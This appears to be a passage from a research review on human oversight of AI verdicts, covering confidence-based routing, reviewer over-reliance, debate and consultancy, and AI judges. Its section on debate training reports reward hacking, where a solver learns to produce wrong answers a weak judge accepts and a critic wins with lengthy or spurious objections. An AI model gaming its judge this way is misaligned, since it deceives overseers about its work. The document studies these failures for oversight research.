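People did better on the sentences that the AI was unsure about. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the people's majority 71.3%. Jain and colleagues therefore used the people's answers for those 280 sentences and the AI's for the other 1,638. This is confidence-based routing, and its accuracy is a weighted average:

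overall accuracy = (AI's share × its accuracy there) + (people's share × their accuracy there)

The paper's figures imply that the AI was right on about 92.4% of the sentences it kept, so:

(0.854 × 92.4%) + (0.146 × 71.3%) = 89.3%

Routing the uncertain sentences to people raised overall accuracy by 1.6 percentage points over the AI alone, and people had to judge only about 15% of the sentences. Routing helped because people's accuracy fell less than the AI's on the uncertain sentences. If people had been no more accurate than the AI on those sentences, overall accuracy would have stayed at 87.7%.

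The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so the gain is probably slightly larger than it would be on new sentences. A range of other thresholds below 74% also beat the AI alone, so the result doesn't depend on choosing exactly 62%.

### What the reviewer should see

The next experiment compared ten groups of about 72 people each. One group worked without help, and the other nine saw different parts of the AI rater's work. One of these saw only the search results, and another saw those plus the quoted evidence. Six saw various combinations of the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence. The last saw two AI write-ups side by side, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate.

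The table gives individual people's accuracy on the 280 uncertain sentences for five of the groups.

| What people saw | All 280 | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
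| Two opposing write-ups | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

The 45% follows from the other figures in its row, since the AI was right on 60.5% of these sentences.

Search results with quoted evidence were the only form of help that clearly raised accuracy overall. They helped people when the AI's verdict was right and did no harm when it was wrong. People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did even better when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, they relied on it too much and did much worse than people with no help. Showing the verdict and confidence score without evidence also caused over-reliance.

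On-screen warnings that the AI could be wrong did not prevent this over-reliance. In a further test, the researchers offered people a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. People without help seem to have tried harder, since they became more accurate on the sentences that the AI had misjudged (67.1%, up from 61.4%). But those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on them.

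Quoted evidence can be useful even when the AI's verdict is wrong. Suppose the AI quotes a page that gives a lake's depth as 90 metres, misreads it as 90 feet, and calls a correct sentence inaccurate. Someone who reads only the quotation can notice that it supports the sentence, but they might not look if they had read a confident explanation first. Newsrooms have a similar reason to treat an AI answer as a lead to check.

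Routing also affects which display works best. Compared with showing evidence alone, adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts gained about 7 points when the AI was right and lost 19 when it was wrong. If those effects were the same for all sentences, the fuller display would be better wherever the AI was right more than about 74% of the time (19 ÷ 25.7). The AI was right on 87.7% of all sentences but only 60.5% of those that went to people. An organisation that tested its review screen on a typical mix of AI answers could therefore choose the wrong display for the hard cases its reviewers would get.

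In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims to assess, each with an AI verdict, a certainty score and two evidence documents. Some people also saw an explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty. The explanations did not significantly change how often people accepted a wrong verdict, which ranged from 32% to 39% across the groups.

However, everyone in that experiment saw the AI's verdict. Warren and colleagues tested adding reasons to the verdict, whereas Jain and colleagues tested adding both the verdict and reasons to the evidence. The two results are compatible if the verdict causes most of the harm.

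Warren and colleagues also found that people read evidence when it is easy to reach. In their experiment, where one click opened a document on the same screen, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies that linked to outside pages, only 10% to 28% of people clicked the links. Explanations reduced this reading. Of the participants who weren't given one, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% of those who were. These results favour showing the council's reviewer the quoted passage beside each claim and leaving out the agent's argument, at least until the reviewer has made a first judgment.

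### How practice changed the results

Jain and colleagues ran the evidence display again with 264 people to collect enough ratings for a majority vote on each sentence. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 uncertain sentences, which raised the whole system's accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%.

This comparison isn't entirely fair to the people who worked without help, because they did so in the first round, while the evidence round was open to everyone who had taken part before. The researchers acknowledge that practice may partly explain the high score. In a later round, after more people in the same pool had experience, the researchers tested people with and without help. Individually, people without help were now right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%.

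| Who judged the 280 uncertain sentences | Accuracy of the whole system |
|---|---|
| The AI | 87.7% |
| People in the first round, no help | 89.3% |
| People in the extra round, evidence | 91.3% |
| Practised people, no help | 90.3% |
| Practised people, evidence | 90.5% |
| Practised people, evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 89.3% |
| Practised people, all of these plus confidence | 88.9% |

The later figures are based on fewer ratings per sentence, so small differences between rounds mean little. Within the practised group, evidence made no significant difference. The fullest display lowered individual accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Practice alone had raised the system's accuracy by one point, so it may account for about half of the two-point gain in the evidence round.

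Routing improved accuracy more consistently than the displays did. Every version in the table that used people was more accurate than the AI alone, including the one with the harmful display.

One possible explanation is that practised people already know how to find good evidence. The AI's quotations then save them some searching but add little they wouldn't have found, while its wrong verdicts can still mislead them. The experiments didn't test this explanation. They also didn't follow the same individuals throughout, so average accuracy may have risen partly because less accurate people stopped taking part.

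People don't necessarily get better at judging news on their own by using an AI system repeatedly. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), 67 people discussed news items with an AI system in three sessions over four weeks. In each session, they first judged the items without help. The accuracy of these unaided judgments was 6.8 points lower in the last session than in the first, but the uncertainty range runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7, so there may have been no change.

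*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) notes that the experiment had no comparison group without AI, so the conversations may not have caused any decline. The review also describes a high-school mathematics experiment in which unrestricted AI help improved students' practice work but lowered their later results when they worked without it. An AI tutor designed to guide students largely avoided this harm. An organisation that wants its reviewers to improve may therefore need to have them do some checks without AI and tell them afterwards which ones they got wrong.

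### The errors that no person saw

The best result in the DeepMind study was 91.3%, which still leaves many wrong verdicts. The paper's figures show roughly where they are:

- The AI alone was wrong on 12.3% of the 1,918 sentences, or about 236.
- It was wrong on 39.5% of the 280 uncertain sentences, or about 111.
- The other 125 errors were therefore among the 1,638 sentences on which it was confident.
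- With evidence, the people's majority was wrong on 15.5% of the 280, or about 43.

About 168 errors remained (125 + 43), and three-quarters of them were in sentences that no person saw. A better display for the reviewers cannot reduce those 125 errors. Even if the reviewers had judged all 280 of their sentences perfectly, the system would have been only 93.5% accurate.

If the trained raters mislabelled 2% of the sentences, up to 33 of the 125 confident verdicts counted as wrong could have been right.

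The case for checking some confident answers at random is still strong. About 7.6% of the AI's confident verdicts were wrong, or one in 13. If the council's system performed the same way, a random sample of 200 confident answers would contain about 15 errors. The council could then estimate the error rate to within about 4 points and see whether the errors had something in common, such as a misread unit. If people checked only the uncertain answers, they would never see such a pattern.

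The choice of checkers matters a lot. Judging by the figures, the majority view of first-round participants was right on about 82% of the confident sentences, compared with 92% for the AI. Suppose such a group checks 100 confident verdicts, and its mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. It would object to about six of the AI's eight errors, but also to about 16 of its 92 correct verdicts. Nearly three-quarters of the objections would be wrong, so letting the group overrule the AI would make the results worse.

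Random checks therefore need reviewers who are better at the task than the AI, or who have more time per answer. An objection from an ordinary reviewer is a good reason to recheck the sources, but not to reverse the verdict immediately.

### When AI confidence is a poor guide

Routing works only if the AI tends to be less confident when it is wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested routing on a wider range of questions. One of the DeepMind study's lead researchers led the project. The 1,886 questions came from nine sources. Some required expert knowledge or reading a long text, and others asked whether somebody was being deceptive. More than 420 people and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered them.

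On the 952 questions in the main test, the AI was right 68.9% of the time, and the majority answer from people was right 49.9% of the time. The best routing rule reached 69.3%, which is about four more correct answers than the AI alone. The study was far too small to distinguish that improvement from chance.

The AI was wrong and the people right on 8.9% of the questions. Sending exactly those questions to people would have given about 78% accuracy, but the AI's confidence scores did not identify them. Routing by confidence failed on the three sets of deception questions, which are the most like those a safety reviewer would face. The scores had an AUROC of about 50% on these sets, so they were no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. On one of the sets, people were slightly more accurate than the AI (83.3% to 81.7%).

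Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with an explanation of each, on questions where its confidence was lowest. This raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's own 37.7%. Accuracy rose 17.4 points when the AI was right, but only 5.3 points when it was wrong, and that smaller gain could be chance. People tended to settle on the first answer shown even when the second was correct.

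In another version, the AI split each question into smaller ones and sent people the parts it was unsure about. This helped with some reading and search questions but not with detecting deception. Given a conversation about gardening, the AI produced subtasks about the advice but none about whether the adviser was acting suspiciously.

Routing can work well between two AI judges. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, had a cheap judge, JEV, choose the better of two answers and sent its uncertain cases to GPT-6. They set the uncertainty threshold before testing it on 1,610 new pairs, which avoids the weakness in DeepMind's choice of threshold. GPT-6 received 31% of the pairs, and the two judges together were 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much.

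JEV's confidence was less useful for detecting its own errors when the wrong answer was written more elaborately than the right one, with an AUROC of 76% compared with 84% when the writing styles matched. People are also most likely to miss wrong answers that are polished. On two new sets of harder questions, the system had to pass on 74% of the pairs to match GPT-6's accuracy.

How well an AI system's confidence predicts whether it is right can affect the amount of human review it needs more than its accuracy does. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 AI agents on 750 audits of patient records, such as deciding whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 would rank almost equally on accuracy, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach a target of 76%, clinicians would have to check 39.2% of GPT-5.4's audits but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, a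 difference of 96 in every 1,000 audits.

### Debate and consultancy

Routing determines which answers people see. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite sides to help a person judge an answer. Ideally, each side exposes the other's errors, so the judge doesn't have to find them alone.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 507 people. The questions covered ten scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half the participants began with a false general belief about their subject.

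Each person chose between two statements, read an exchange about them, and chose again. In the debate condition, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. In the consultancy condition, one copy argued for a single statement, which could be true or false, and the person could ask it questions.

| Share of people who chose the true statement | Before | After |
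|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The rise with debate was statistically significant. Consultancy made no clear difference, which makes sense, because an adviser who argues equally well for true and false statements gives the listener little reason to believe either.

The case for debate over consultancy is weaker than it looks in the table. The debate group started 10 points lower, so it had more room to improve. The percentages are consistent with 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group. With groups of that size, a gap like the final 9-point one would arise by chance about one time in four. And 57.6% isn't far above the 50% expected from guessing.

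The experiment also had no group that only read neutral sources, so it shows that a debate can move people's beliefs towards the truth, but not that a debate would help them more than a page of quoted evidence.

People who were confident in their answers were right more often. Among those who read a debate about the question they were answering, 61.3% chose the true statement. Among those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100, 74.0% did. An organisation could use such ratings to decide which human judgments need a second opinion.

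Combining several people's answers helped too. When Carro and colleagues grouped individual answers and took a majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident people raised accuracy after the debate to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the question after reading the debate added nothing, as accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. In the DeepMind study, taking the majority of separate ratings made with evidence raised accuracy from 75.1% to 84.5%. Collecting separate answers is easier than organising a meeting, and it prevents people from talking colleagues out of correct answers.

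The AI judges gave mixed results. With no instructions about what to believe beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% after reading the debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that could be chance, and the small open model Gemma fell from 72% to 48%. Three other leading models changed little.

These models started with much higher accuracy than the people, so most had less room to improve. Even after its accuracy declined, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the true statement far more often than people who had read a debate. The results give reason to doubt that debate improves AI judges, but they don't show that people are better judges.

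### Why debate helped in one study but not another

DeepMind's opposing write-ups were also a kind of debate, but people who saw them were no more accurate than people working without help, whether the AI's main verdict was right or wrong. These readers did not over-rely on the AI, possibly because they ignored both write-ups.

The two debates differed in several ways. DeepMind's had only one turn, so neither side could answer the other, and the model had no training in arguing for both sides. The debate text was twice as long as the text in the next longest display. DeepMind's participants could search the web, and those without help were right 67.3% of the time, whereas Carro and colleagues' debate group started at 41.3%. Changing just one of these things might have changed either study's result.

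*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests a more specific explanation, based on experiments with AI judges. One AI system solved a programming problem or logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker AI system judged whether the solution was correct. Adding the critic helped in three of five model pairings, reducing how often judges accepted wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points.

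The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the two pairings that showed no benefit, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objection without testing it. Elasky and colleagues call this a hypothesis, since five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

They also found that one critique worked about as well as a longer exchange. A single critique resembles the question a newsroom's second reviewer asks. For the council, a critic might write, "The agent calculated the average three times and reported the largest result." The reviewer can confirm that from the log without hearing the agent's reply.

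### Debate as a way to train AI

Debate may also help during training, before a system reaches a reviewer. Developers often train a model by rewarding it when an AI judge approves its answers. The model can then learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses instead of answering correctly, which researchers call reward hacking.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested whether a critic could prevent this. They trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as its judge. In the debate version, the model also learned to play a critic that argued the solution was wrong. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the solver and critic split the reward in proportion to the votes. If six votes favoured the solution, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

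Without the critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it learned to produce wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With the critic, accuracy peaked slightly higher, at 74.7% instead of 72.6%, and stayed near its peak for much longer. Training with the correct answers reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap (2.1 of 4.7 percentage points).

The steadier accuracy matters more than the extra two points, because developers without an answer key can't see when accuracy has peaked and so don't know when to stop training.

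The critic can also learn to cheat. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words solved that problem but left the critic less room to explain a complicated error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to this kind of cheating unless developers restrict the players. They describe a similar experiment by Wells and others, in which the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

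These results are consistent with the failure of the opposing write-ups. A critic that helps a reviewer has to make the error clear in the case being reviewed, while a critic used in training only has to expose wrong answers often enough that producing them no longer benefits the model. So far the evidence comes from mathematics, where researchers could check every answer themselves, and the judges were AIs rather than humans.

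### How far the participants resemble investigators

Almost everyone who judged AI output in these experiments was a member of the public paid by the hour. In the first DeepMind round, people rated about 25 sentences an hour. An investigator, by contrast, may spend hours on one clip, phone the person who filmed it, and answer publicly for the result.

Groups of ordinary people can come close to professionals on some tasks. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021), small, politically balanced groups agreed closely with professional fact-checkers about the accuracy of 207 news articles that Facebook had flagged for checking.

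*A Modest Ox*, a comment on that study from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, urges some caution. Its title refers to Francis Galton's account of a crowd at a country fair whose guesses of an ox's weight averaged close to the truth. False news differs from the ox's weight because the people who publish it benefit from making it look true. If everyone in a group is fooled in the same way, averaging their answers doesn't help.

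The historians in the lateral reading study showed that general education is no substitute for practice at checking. Trained investigators are probably more like DeepMind's practised participants than its new ones. If so, an AI system's quoted evidence would improve their accuracy only a little, though it might still save them time. The system's verdicts could make them less accurate. Experience doesn't remove that risk, since a few of the journalists in the role-playing exercises also relied too much on a detector.

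The age of the AI systems also matters. DeepMind's AI rater used a 2024 model, which was uncertain about 280 sentences. A current model would be uncertain about different sentences, and people might do better than it on fewer of them. To test this, researchers would need to give a verification desk a current model's uncertain answers, mixed with some of its confident ones, without telling anyone which were which. Half of the staff would also get quoted evidence.
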